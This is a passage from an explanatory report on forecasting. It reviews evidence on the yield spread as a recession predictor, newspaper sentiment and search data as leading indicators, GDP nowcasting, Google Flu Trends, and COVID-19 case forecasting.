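| Latest GDP growth | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Term spread plus stock prices | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

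One quarter ahead, the spread was useful, but stock prices, the leading index and a survey of purchasing managers all did better. From two quarters on, the spread had the best score of any single indicator, and it was most useful three to four quarters ahead. At seven and eight quarters, it did worse than forecasting a constant probability.

The leading index has an unfair advantage at one quarter because Stock and Watson chose its seven components in 1989 for their fit to past business cycles, and the test covers many of the same years. The index gave only a weak signal in the 1990–1991 recession, which came later. The model using the spread alone showed a rising probability of recession beforehand, though the signal was weaker than before earlier recessions and peaked slightly early.

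Adding a second indicator to the spread usually worsened forecasts beyond one quarter, as one would expect when the coefficients are estimated from so few recessions. Stock prices were the most consistent exception. Adding GDP growth as a third variable greatly improved the one-quarter forecast and worsened all the others.

For recessions, the closest equivalent of lagged history is whether the economy is already in one. Estrella and Mishkin found that this variable was significant at horizons of up to two quarters, but forecasters can rarely use it because the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which sets the standard dates for US recessions, may take a year or more to announce them.

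The test period contains only four recessions, so the exact shape of the decay is uncertain. When Estrella and Mishkin fitted the model on later data and used it to predict the 1950s, the score for 1955–1959 peaked at 0.19 five quarters ahead, instead of 0.33 three quarters ahead.

### The spread against professional forecasters

Professional forecasters can see the yield curve and other data, so one would expect them to predict recessions at least as well as a model that uses only the yield curve. Rudebusch and Williams (2007) tested this in *Forecasting Recessions*, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Since 1968, the survey has asked a panel of typically about 34 economists for the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four.

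They counted any quarter of falling GDP as a recession, to match the survey question. Their probit model used the previous quarter's average spread because the survey panel would have known it. Their three-quarter-ahead forecast therefore uses the spread from four quarters before the target quarter, which Estrella and Mishkin would call a four-quarter horizon.

The table converts their root mean squared errors into forecast skill relative to a constant probability equal to the share of quarters in which GDP fell (19 of 154 in the full sample and 4 of 77 from 1988).

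| Quarters ahead | Professionals, 1968–2007 | Spread, 1968–2007 | Professionals, 1988–2007 | Spread, 1988–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.11 | −0.36 | 0.02 |

Professional forecasters were more accurate for the current quarter, and the yield spread was more accurate from two quarters ahead onward in the full sample. At three and four quarters, the spread's advantage was significant at the 5 percent level in five of six comparisons. Rudebusch and Williams call it a puzzle that the advantage lasted after 1987, because economists had published the spread's forecasting record by then.

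However, the spread's own skill was small, at most 0.19 in the full sample and close to zero after 1987. It did better than the professional forecasters in the later years mostly because they kept giving about a 20 percent chance of falling GDP four quarters ahead during long expansions.

The constant-probability reference is also too strong, because nobody in 1988 knew that GDP would fall in only 5 percent of the following quarters. GDP had fallen in 19 percent of quarters since late 1968. A constant forecast of 19 percent would have had a root mean squared error of 0.264 after 1987, close to the professionals' 0.259 at four quarters. The spread model's error was lower, at 0.220, mainly because it gave low probabilities during expansions.

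Later work supports the comparison. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, found that the result held when they extended the sample to include the 2007–2009 recession and varied the estimation periods and GDP measures. *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, also lists a 2024 study by Coe and Vahey, which found that both the spread and a measure of financial conditions did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons.

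### Growth is a harder target than recessions

The spread has a much less stable record of predicting GDP growth. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested up to 73 predictors in each of seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They added one predictor at a time to an autoregression and compared the forecasts with those of the autoregression alone in 1971–1984 and 1985–1999.

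For US GDP growth over the next four quarters, adding the term spread to an autoregression cut the mean squared error (MSE) by 52 percent in the first period but raised it to 2.51 times the autoregression's in the second. The German gain also disappeared, as the MSE ratio rose from 0.51 to 1.09. In the second period, the spread improved forecasts in Canada and Japan but not in the other five countries.

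The US reversal happened mostly because the autoregression became more accurate. Its typical error fell from 3.19 percentage points to 1.31 as the economy became steadier, while the typical error of the forecast with the spread hardly changed (about 2.2 points before and 2.1 after). The spread predicted the large swings of the 1970s and early 1980s well, but there were few such swings afterwards.

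Other asset prices did no better. Stock and Watson had 211 combinations of country, asset-price predictor and output measure at the four-quarter horizon:

- 10 percent beat the autoregression in both periods.
- 21 percent beat it only in 1971–1984.
- 16 percent beat it only in 1985–1999.
- 53 percent beat it in neither.

If success in the two periods were unrelated, about 8 percent would have succeeded in both. A predictor's record in the first period was therefore almost no help in predicting its record in the second.

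Chance alone does not explain such large changes. Stock and Watson simulated data in which each predictor kept a fixed relation to its target, taken from their actual series. The middle half of the changes in the MSE ratio between periods spanned 0.12 in the simulations and 0.34 in the real data. Significance tests on past data did not identify the reliable predictors. For output growth, 44 percent of predictors passed such a test, but only 12 percent beat the autoregression in both periods at two quarters.

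Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, found that forecasts from single predictors were on average less accurate than the autoregression, while combinations of those forecasts, such as the simple mean, were often more accurate than it.

The recession probit was more stable than these growth regressions. Rudebusch and Williams report that its coefficients changed little from the mid-1980s. A probit only has to separate recessions from expansions, so it doesn't need to distinguish growth of 2 percent from growth of 4 percent.

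### The inversion of 2022 to 2024

The US yield curve inverted in the second half of 2022, after the Federal Reserve began raising rates quickly to bring down inflation. According to Angry Bear's *Updating the long leading indicators* (2026), both the 10-year minus 2-year spread and the 10-year minus 3-month spread signalled a recession. The first began to return to normal in late 2024 and the second in 2025.

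No recession followed in 2023 or 2024, and official estimates put GDP growth at nearly 3 percent in both years. K-Dense, an AI company, fitted a probit to each spread as a demonstration. The 3-month spread of −1.22 points in December 2023 implied a 66.8 percent chance of a recession twelve months later, or 59 percent using the New York Fed's coefficients. The 2-year spread of −0.44 points implied a 32.9 percent chance. K-Dense counts both of its results as false positives, which is a harsh label for the 2-year result because a one-in-three chance of a recession is not a prediction that one will happen.

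The verdict also depends a little on how a recession is defined. GDP fell slightly in the first quarter of 2025, when companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs. Rudebusch and Williams's rule would count that as a recession quarter, but it was not the kind of broad downturn the NBER looks for.

Adding a second predictor produced an even stronger false alarm. Crump and Gospodinov's *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) adds the gap between the 3-month yield and its average over the previous three years. In late 2023 this model gave an 83 percent chance of a recession starting within a year.

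The yield curve's signal may have weakened. An inversion shows that investors expect short-term rates to fall, but the reason can vary. Before most earlier recessions, investors expected a weaker economy. In 2023, with inflation coming down from its highest level in four decades, they could expect rate cuts without expecting a recession. Estrella and Mishkin noted earlier that the spread mixes expected inflation with expected real interest rates. On this view, the spread would be a poor guide whenever a large fall in inflation is likely. The spread also largely stopped predicting US growth after 1985, which shows that its relation to the economy can change.

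One false alarm arguably proves little about whether the yield spread still predicts recessions. If the spread works and gives a 60 percent chance of recession, there should still be no recession four times in ten. Suppose someone initially put the chance that the spread had become useless at 10 percent, and the chance of a recession in that case at the usual 15 percent or so. Seeing no recession is then about 2.1 times as likely if the spread is useless as if it works (0.85/0.40), which raises the probability that it is useless from 10 to 19 percent. Counting the two years of inversion as two independent failures would raise it to about 33 percent, but they were largely one episode.

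The probabilities are also imprecise. Crump and Gospodinov created 999 alternative histories by reshuffling blocks of past data, and re-estimated the simpler model on each one. For April 2025, the model gave a 51 percent chance of a recession within a year, with a 68 percent interval of 39 to 64 percent. The United States has had only twelve recessions since the Second World War. The yield curve inverted before the one in 2020, but bond investors did not foresee the pandemic that caused it.

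The second case is statistically stronger, though the first offers a plausible reason why this episode was different. Rudebusch and Williams observe that in the 20 years before their study, forecasters often cited similar special factors to dismiss the curve's signals, and did worse than the model. The New York Fed's published probability can't help settle the matter, because its coefficients were estimated on data ending in 2009, before this episode.

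### Other spreads

The yield curve's signal can depend on which two Treasury yields are compared. In early 2022, the spreads based on the 2-year and 3-month yields diverged. The San Francisco Fed's *Current Recession Risk According to the Yield Curve* (2022) argued for the 3-month spread, partly because its past predictions were more accurate. In May 2022, that spread still implied only a modest recession risk.

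The near-term forward spread is the 3-month rate that markets imply for six quarters from now, minus the 3-month rate today. It measures where investors expect short-term rates to go over the next year and a half, and because it doesn't use long-term yields, it avoids most of the premium that affects them. According to *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), Engstrom and Sharpe (2019) found that it was a better leading indicator of economic activity than long-term spreads. But like the ordinary spread, it turns negative when investors expect rate cuts because inflation is falling, which is a weakness in a period like 2023.

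Credit spreads measure the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government on debt of the same maturity. They widen when lenders worry about defaults or become less willing to lend. Estrella and Mishkin tested the gap between six-month commercial paper (short-term company debt) and Treasury bills. It was a significant predictor of recessions one quarter ahead in the full sample, but out of sample it did worse than assuming a constant probability of recession at all eight horizons.

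Other measures, such as credit spreads, may predict better than the term spread. *The Role of Credit in Predicting US Recessions* cites several studies, including Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012), that found credit spreads to be significant predictors of the business cycle. The commercial paper result is a reason to seek out-of-sample evidence before preferring credit spreads to the term spread.

### Judging an indicator that works a year ahead

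The spread may predict so little one quarter ahead because its effect takes several periods to build up, like that of the slow indicator in the two-variable system. Another reason is that the Federal Reserve often cuts rates once a recession begins. The curve then steepens while the economy is still shrinking, which distorts forecasts for the current and next quarter.

The best forecast therefore draws on different information at different horizons. Rudebusch and Williams averaged the professionals' recession probabilities with those from the spread model and found the weights that would have worked best after 1987. Nearly all the weight went to the professionals for the current quarter, and all of it went to the spread model four quarters ahead. These weights were chosen in hindsight from a period with only two recessions, and checking whether they still hold may take many years because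 recessions are rare.

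## Does sentiment help, and how far ahead?

Sentiment indicators use surveys, news articles or internet searches to measure the mood or expectations of households, company managers and journalists, while the yield curve reflects what bond investors expect. In Ardia, Bluteau and Boudt (2019), *Questioning the news about economic growth*, newspaper sentiment did not improve forecasts of US industrial production one to six months ahead, but it did at nine and twelve months. Studies of other countries and targets only partly support this pattern, and some find that sentiment improves forecasts for the current quarter.

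### Surveys, news text and search volume

Surveys measure confidence by asking people directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Measures of Consumer Confidence* describes two monthly US surveys, one run by the University of Michigan and the other by the Conference Board, a business research group. Each has five multiple-choice questions, two about current conditions and three about the outlook. The European Commission runs monthly surveys of consumers and of firms in industry, services, retail and construction. Survey results are published quickly and revised little, but the questions are fixed.

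News sentiment is a score computed from the words in articles. Newspapers appear daily, nobody revises them, and the forecaster can pick any topic, including ones that surveys mostly leave out, such as monetary policy. But newspapers also report official statistics, so part of the score repeats information the forecaster already has.

Search volume shows how often people look something up. Google Trends, the usual source, reports it on a relative scale from 0 to 100 instead of as counts, and the scale depends on the period requested. If a later month is twice as busy as the old peak, the old peak falls from 100 to 50 in the next download. So a forecaster can't simply combine figures downloaded on different dates.

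### How much does consumer confidence add?

Consumer confidence tends to fall when unemployment rises or share prices drop, and forecasters already have data on both. Ludvigson (2004), in *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending*, found that the popular US surveys contain some information about future growth in consumer spending, but that much of it is also in other economic and financial indicators. The information found only in the surveys explained only a modest amount of the remaining variation. In the two-variable system, this is the case where the indicator can mostly be inferred from the forecaster's other data.

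Surveys may add more in Europe. *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, 2024) tested six European Commission survey indices as predictors of GDP growth in five countries. The regressions also included past GDP growth, industrial production, prices, unemployment, the other surveys and news sentiment. Consumer confidence was a strong predictor in France and Italy, mostly at long horizons. Confidence among construction and service firms helped at medium and long horizons in Spain and the United Kingdom. The paper corrected the p-values for testing many horizons, but these results are only in-sample.

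### From articles to an index

The simplest text score counts words. The researcher takes a list of positive words and a list of negative ones, and computes for each article

s = (positive words − negative words) / all words

A 400-word article with 12 positive and 20 negative words scores (12 − 20)/400 = −0.02. Ardia and colleagues also reversed the sign of any word that follows a negation such as "not" or "never". Results depend on the word list. One of their lists, designed for finance, has 354 positive and 2,355 negative words, while a general-purpose list has nearly 12,000 of each. They used seven lists and used the data to choose between them.

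A single article says little, so the next step is to average. For each day, Ardia and colleagues averaged the scores of all articles on a topic, and then averaged the daily figures over the past 180 days. The weight on news from i days ago is proportional to

(i/180)ᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − i/180)ᵇ⁻¹

With a = b = 1, every day counts equally. With a = 1 and b = 7, half the weight falls on the latest 17 days, and with a = 7 and b = 1, half falls on news more than 163 days old. Seven word lists, 44 topics and 16 combinations of a and b give 4,928 sentiment indices.

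Scoring every word in an article can mix together the tone of different subjects. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*, score only the words grammatically linked to a chosen term, such as "economy" or "inflation". If a sentence describes the economy as becoming more vulnerable, "vulnerable" contributes a negative score and "more" strengthens it. Each word has a value between −1 and 1, and the day's index is the sum over all relevant sentences, so it reflects the volume of news as well as its tone.

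Even this method scores some news oddly. In its dictionary "interest" is a positive word, so news of rising interest rates counts as good news. This does little harm in a regression, where the index can have a negative coefficient, but it means the index does not directly measure optimism.

For their European study, the same three researchers machine-translated French, German, Italian and Spanish articles into English, because the grammatical rules they use work only in English. An ECB working paper (2025) instead uses word lists in the original languages.

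### A test on US industrial production

Ardia and colleagues collected 338,408 articles about the US economy, published in 18 newspapers between 1994 and 2016. They forecast total growth in industrial production over the next 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 months.

The models without news already included past growth in industrial production and roughly 130 to 150 macroeconomic, financial and survey series, among them the term spread, the Michigan sentiment index and the Conference Board's confidence measures. One version used these series directly and another compressed them into a few common factors. Ardia and colleagues added the 4,928 sentiment indices to each version and compared the forecasts, using vintage macroeconomic data from August 1999 onwards.

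An ordinary regression can't estimate thousands of coefficients from a few years of monthly data. They used the elastic net, which chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

average squared error + λ₁·[λ₂·Σ|θ| + (1 − λ₂)·Σθ²]

The absolute-value term sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those predictors. The squared term shrinks the coefficients and spreads the weight across predictors that move together, as many sentiment indices do. λ₁ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and λ₂, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty did not apply to the coefficient on past industrial production growth.

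The table gives the horizons at which news sentiment significantly improved the forecasts at the 5 percent level. The critical values account for the larger model containing the smaller one.

| Test period | Forecasts at 1 month | Forecasts at 12 months | Horizons with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample, 2001–2016 | 192 | 168 | 9 and 12 months |
| Before the crisis, to June 2007 | 78 | 54 | 12 months |
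| Crisis, July 2007 to December 2009 | 30 | 30 | 6 and 9 months (root mean squared error only) |
| After the crisis, from January 2010 | 84 | 84 | 9 and 12 months |

During the crisis, sentiment reduced the root mean squared error but not the mean absolute error, so it probably helped avoid a few very large errors without making the typical forecast more accurate.

Ardia and colleagues also replaced each part of the design with a simple average. Averaging the 16 ways of weighting news by age worsened the forecasts most, followed by averaging the topics and then the word lists. The differences were largest at the twelve-month horizon.

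### Why would the gain come late?

Ardia and colleagues suggest that sentiment takes time to affect behaviour. Financial markets can react to news almost immediately, but households and firms change their spending, production and investment more slowly, and those changes appear in the growth figures later still. Monetary policy has a similar lag. The Bank of England has estimated that its interest-rate decisions have their fullest effect on output after about one year.

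The gain from sentiment could also grow with the horizon even if its effect is not delayed, because the target is total growth over the period. Suppose sentiment shifts growth by the same amount in every month of the coming year, that this amount has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and that everything else adds independent monthly noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Sentiment then explains 2 percent of the variance of growth over one month, 11 percent over six months and 20 percent over twelve. A test that finds no gain at one month and a gain at twelve could reflect either a delayed effect or this accumulation. Forecasting growth in each future month separately would help to distinguish them.

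The main limit on the evidence is the small amount of data behind each forecast. Ardia and colleagues refitted their models on a rolling window of 60 months. At the twelve-month horizon, those 60 overlapping outcomes cover only five separate years, yet the elastic net had to choose among more than 5,000 predictors. Cross-validation, the usual way to set the elastic net's penalties, was unstable in such small, overlapping samples, so they used a criterion that weighs fit against the number of coefficients kept. That criterion treats the 60 outcomes as independent, so it probably penalizes extra coefficients too little at long horizons.

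The short window also hurts the models without news, which were estimated from more than a hundred series over 60 months. Ardia and colleagues did not compare either group with a plain autoregression or a long-run mean. Earlier evidence from Galbraith and Tkacz puts the content horizon of industrial production growth at about a month, so the gain at twelve months could be an improvement on a forecast that was worse than the mean.

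A short window has the advantage that the model can adapt when relationships change. Articles about output contributed most to the twelve-month forecasts before the crisis, articles about surveys during it, and articles about prices and interest rates afterwards. The survey topics cover at most 5,451 of the 338,408 articles. It is hard to tell whether the economy changed or the elastic net selected different predictors by chance.

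A smaller concern is hindsight in the word lists. Six of the seven came out between 2008 and 2016, so a forecaster in 2003 could not have used them. This advantage is probably small, because most words hardly change in meaning.

### Other countries and other targets

Five other studies of news cover different targets and horizons. *Do Media Data Help to Predict German Industrial Production?* (Ulbricht, Kholodilin and Thomas, 2016) uses sentiment scores of leading German media. *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting* (Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud, 2020) compares 22.5 million articles from Dow Jones, a business news company, with a standard database of more than 100 US economic series. *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment* (Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz, 2024) uses 15 European newspapers and covers only the current quarter. Barbaglia and colleagues wrote the other two,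 one on the United States and one on Europe.

| Study | Target | Horizons tested | Where news helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulbricht and colleagues | German industrial production | 1 to 12 months | 10 to 12 months |
| Barbaglia and colleagues, US | GDP, industrial production, consumer prices, jobs | The period just ended, the current one and later ones | Mostly beyond the current period |
| Barbaglia and colleagues, Europe | GDP in five countries | 15 to 495 days before publication | Most at 1 to 4 quarters |
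| Ellingsen and colleagues | US GDP, consumption, investment | Current quarter and the next two | Consumption, especially 1 quarter ahead |
| Ashwin and colleagues | Euro area GDP | Current quarter | Early in the quarter |

The German result is the closest match to Ardia and colleagues' finding. Ulbricht and colleagues added one indicator at a time to an autoregression, for 171 models in all, and used real-time data. News about future events was useful 10 to 12 months ahead, including during and after the 2008–2009 recession. Because one of so many models could look best by chance, they used the model confidence set, which starts with all the models and drops the worst one repeatedly until the remaining models do not differ significantly in accuracy.

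But the two results are not fully independent. Both concern total growth in industrial production, both use 60-month windows, and the test periods overlap from 2005 to 2014. The German test at twelve months covers only about eight separate years, one of which includes the largest fall in output in decades.

For European GDP, Barbaglia and colleagues tested news sentiment from 2007 to 2019 against a model with past growth, three macroeconomic series and six survey indices. Some sentiment indices cut the MSE by more than 20 percent at some horizons, with the largest cuts one to four quarters ahead. Of the 30 combinations of six sentiment indices and five countries, 8 were significant at the 5 percent level at horizons of more than about half a year before publication, against one or two expected by chance. None of those 8 was in Germany or the United Kingdom. The count was also 8 at shorter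 horizons, so the gains near the release date are smaller, but the evidence for them is about as broad as it is a year before.

The average of the six sentiment forecasts did better, beating the model without news at the longer horizons in all five countries and at the shorter horizons in every country except Italy. Some of this gain may come from averaging six slightly different models, which usually reduces estimation error whatever the models contain.

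The gains in France, Italy and Spain came largely during the recessions between 2008 and 2013. News therefore resembles the inflation indicators that helped mostly in turbulent years. The five countries shared much of that downturn, so they are not five separate tests. Barbaglia and colleagues also describe their earlier US gains as episodic.

Barbaglia and colleagues found the opposite for monthly series. News was more useful for forecasting unemployment, industrial production and consumer prices one to three months ahead than later. The choice of target probably explains part of the conflict with Ardia and colleagues. Barbaglia and colleagues forecast growth in a single month, and in the invented example above, sentiment explained only 2 percent of one month's growth but 20 percent of a year's.

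### Is it the tone of the news that matters?

Ellingsen and colleagues used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to appear together, to sort news articles into 80 topics, and tracked how much space each topic received every month. When they added the articles' tone, meaning whether the news was good or bad, forecasts of consumption got worse and those of GDP and investment hardly changed. They note that their measure of tone was simple, and a better one might help. Even so, at least some of the value of news comes from what journalists choose to write about.

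They forecast consumption, investment and GDP with news alone and with economic data alone, from 1996 to early 2020. For consumption, the news forecast was more accurate in 7 of 9 combinations of horizon and month of the quarter. For investment, the economic data forecast was more accurate in every combination, and for GDP the differences were not significant. They suggest that households, which make most consumption decisions, rely on the news more than professionals do when forming expectations.

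The table shows the MSE of the best news model relative to an autoregression and to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, for forecasts made at the end of the first month of a quarter. (They report ratios of root mean squared errors, squared here.)

| Target | Compared with | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Autoregression | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
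| Consumption | Professionals | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Investment | Autoregression | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Investment | Professionals | 2.37 | 2.25 | 1.93 |
| GDP | Autoregression | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GDP | Professionals | 1.93 | 1.66 | 1.30 |

The gains over the autoregression are statistically significant only for consumption, and those gains shrink as the horizon grows. Ellingsen and colleagues picked the best news model after seeing the results, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. But when they combined the news and data forecasts using only past performance, news still received more than 70 percent of the weight for consumption in most of the sample.

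Professional forecasters also read the news, and they were more accurate in every comparison. Nearly all of their advantage in forecasting current-quarter consumption came from the 2008–2009 recession, when a person could recognise an unusual situation faster than a model trained on past averages.

Differences in persistence may explain why news helps at different horizons in different studies. Ellingsen and colleagues' topic series are much less persistent than the economic series, since a topic is prominent for a while and then disappears. In the two-variable system, an indicator that fades quickly adds less at long horizons. Ardia and colleagues averaged sentiment over up to 180 days, which makes it change more slowly. The two studies also forecast different targets, so this explanation is a guess.

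### News as an early substitute for official data

News can also help because it is available before official data. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes its early estimate of GDP about 45 days after the quarter ends. One month into a quarter, that estimate is still about 105 days away, and forecasters have almost no official data for the quarter. Ashwin and colleagues found that newspaper text improved euro area forecasts most at this stage, before other indicators were available. Similarly, Ellingsen and colleagues found that forecasts from economic data improved as the quarter went on, while those from news barely changed.

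This gain requires only that newspapers describe current conditions before the official data arrive, not that sentiment leads the economy, and it disappears once those data are out. The delayed effect that Ardia and colleagues propose would last for months. Both effects could be at work, which would explain why gains appear early in the current quarter and again several quarters ahead.

Text from business surveys gives a similar near-term gain. SUERF, a European forum for central bankers and economists, summarises an ECB study in which ChatGPT scored press releases about surveys of purchasing managers. The scores improved forecasts of current-quarter euro area GDP by about 20 percent on average, excluding the two most recent years. A language model may also have learned from its training data how the economy turned out, which would make its scores look more useful for past quarters than they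 would be for new ones.

### Search data and very short histories

There is less evidence on economic searches. Besher, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, forecast three monthly indices that measure uncertainty about climate policy from newspaper articles. Their candidate predictors were 137 macroeconomic and financial variables and Google searches on climate topics. Their model first gives each predictor some chance of having a coefficient of exactly zero, then keeps the predictors that the data support strongly enough. They report that search data added predictive power beyond the economic variables.

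However, the target is itself a measure of news coverage. A new climate bill can lead people to search and journalists to write at about the same time. Searches are therefore probably more closely related to this target than to GDP or consumer spending, so the result can't be carried over to those.

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026), in *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, tested outside indicators with only 19 annual observations. They forecast the number of new students at one university a year ahead, separately for domestic and international students. One indicator was the volume of Google searches for the university's name. The other was a 0-to-100 index of the pressure on the university, which language models scored from written evidence about each year. The index rose from 15 in 2007 to 95 in 2021 and fell to 39 in 2025.

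They compared three families of pretrained forecasting models with a no-change forecast and a standard regression model. The value of each indicator depended on the model and on the group of students:

- For domestic students, the pressure index improved the Chronos-Bolt models, but it made both the standard regression and TimesFM, another pretrained model, much worse.
- For international students, searches improved the medium-sized version of Moirai and some of the Chronos-Bolt models. They worsened the small version of Moirai, which had been the most accurate of all without any indicator.

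Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that search data should be optional. Chance could easily reorder their ranking, because they compare more than ten models on at most 18 one-year forecasts for each group. The pressure index may also benefit from hindsight. The researchers told the language models to use only evidence from the year being scored, but models trained years later may still have learned what happened next. A safer test would fix the indicator and the model now and score them on enrolments in the coming years, although one university would need a decade to produce ten results.

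## Do fast activity measures help at short horizons?

Newspaper sentiment and the yield curve seem to help most several months ahead. Other indicators move with the target or slightly ahead of it, and come out before the official figure. For example, US payroll figures come out before GDP for the same quarter, and health officials can get virus levels in sewage before counts of hospital patients. Such indicators help most in estimating the present and the next few weeks. They have usually improved only modestly on a good forecast that uses the target's history alone, and at least one careful test found no improvement.

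### What a head start is worth

Suppose an official figure comes out d periods late. Someone who forecasts h periods ahead from its history must then look h + d periods past the last known value, so an AR(1) has a skill of φ²⁽ʰ⁺ᵈ⁾ instead of φ²ʰ. A fast measure that revealed today's value exactly would restore the lost skill. Its marginal gain is

φ²ʰ(1 − φ²ᵈ)

The table shows this for a weekly series with φ = 0.9 whose official figures arrive two weeks late.

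| Weeks ahead | Skill, history alone | Skill with the fast measure | Marginal gain | Cut in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 7% |

The gain is largest at h = 0, where the forecast is an estimate of the present (a nowcast), and shrinks by 19 percent with each further week. Real measures are noisy, and one that removes only half of the error variance in the estimate of today's value gives half the gain of a noise-free one at every horizon. If the measure also leads the target, the gain starts to shrink later.

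Wastewater data have both advantages for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. According to *Flush with Data*, from the US public health agency CDC, infected people shed the most virus in their stool around the time symptoms begin, and hospitalization often follows one to two weeks later. Admissions data can take a week or more to reach the CDC, while wastewater results are often available within a week of sampling.

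### Estimating GDP before the quarter ends

The US government publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends. By then, forecasters have monthly figures on jobs, production, retail sales and trade for most of the quarter.

Early months count heavily in quarterly GDP growth because it compares the average level of output in one quarter with the average in the quarter before. Quarterly growth is therefore roughly a weighted sum of five monthly growth rates, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the last two months of the previous quarter and 1, 2/3 and 1/3 on the three months of the current one. If monthly growth is white noise and the monthly data measure it exactly, the skill of a GDP forecast depends only on which months are known.

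| Latest month with data | Skill for this quarter | Skill for next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Last month of the previous quarter | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| First month of this quarter | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Second month | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Third month | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The first month alone adds 0.48. A forecast from past quarterly GDP would have a skill of only about 0.05 for the next unpublished quarter. Actual monthly data cover only part of GDP, and if they explain 60 percent of each month's variation, every number in the table falls by 40 percent. The gains would still be large within the quarter, small for the next quarter and zero beyond it. Actual growth is somewhat persistent, especially in recessions, so the gain extends a little further.

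Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, gave the first formal account of how each data release changes the estimate of GDP. They compressed about 200 monthly US series into a few common factors and tracked the factors with a Kalman filter, which works even when some series end earlier than others. A new figure changes the estimate only if it differs from the model's prediction. The estimate became steadily more precise as the quarter's data came in.

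An earlier version of their paper separated the timing of a release from its content. The Philadelphia Fed's business survey moved the estimate more than the government's employment report because the survey came out first. Once they controlled for timing, official data on real activity mattered much more. A survey can therefore be very useful in the second week of a month and nearly redundant by the end. The advantage of newspaper text early in a quarter, described in the previous section, has the same cause.

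Professional forecasters follow all these releases, so their record indicates how long the advantage lasts. Ellingsen and colleagues' figures imply that, for forecasts made one month into a quarter between 1996 and early 2020, the professionals' MSE for GDP growth was lower than an autoregression's by 50 percent for the current quarter, 43 percent one quarter ahead and 28 percent two quarters ahead. The advantage shrinks more slowly than in the table, perhaps because the professionals also use judgement and because the sample includes the 2008–2009 recession, when growth was persistently negative.

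Monthly data can also mislead when the link between a long-reliable indicator and the target changes. In early 2025, US importers rushed to bring in gold before possible tariffs. The official GDP accounts leave out gold bought as an investment, but GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate, initially treated it like any other import. Imports reduce measured GDP unless they show up in spending or stocks elsewhere in the accounts, so the gold lowered the estimate. GDPNow's final estimate for the first quarter was an annual rate of −2.7 percent, or −1.5 percent in a version adjusted for gold, while the first official figure was −0.3 percent.

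### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was the best-known attempt to use a fast measure for disease. It estimated the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness, which the CDC publishes one to two weeks late. Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) tested 50 million common search queries and kept the 45 that best tracked the CDC's figures. They estimated the current share from the volume of those queries, which was available within about a day. The model did not use past CDC figures as inputs.

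Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and Google revised it. It then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) compared it with a simple model that used lagged CDC figures and the season.

| Estimate of current flu-like illness | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Lagged CDC data | 0.311 |
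| Both together | 0.232 |

The lagged official data were much more accurate than the search data, but adding the search data to them cut the error by another 25 percent. This suggests that the search data were useful, although people often cite the episode as proof that they are worthless. Google's mistake was to use the searches in place of lagged history.

Lazer and colleagues gave two reasons for the overestimates. First, choosing 45 queries out of 50 million to fit 1,152 data points was bound to pick up some that merely peaked in winter, such as searches about high-school basketball, which the developers had to remove by hand. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. Once it began suggesting health-related searches, flu queries could rise without any change in illness.

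Later work mostly confirmed that the search data had some value. Preis and Moat (2014) refitted a model every week on a sliding window, which allowed the relation between searches and illness to change. Adding Google Flu Trends to past flu levels reduced the out-of-sample error of the current week's estimate by 16 to 53 percent, depending on the length of the window. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) showed that repeating the latest CDC figure was more accurate than using Google Flu Trends alone. These results are compatible because only Preis and Moat combined the search data with past flu levels. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

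### Five indicators for COVID-19 cases

McDonald and colleagues tested fast measures against history more carefully than anyone had for flu. They forecast the seven-day average of new daily COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, 7 to 21 days ahead, in 306 US hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. They made forecasts every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. Because the shortest horizon equals the length of the average, the forecasts never covered days whose cases were already known.

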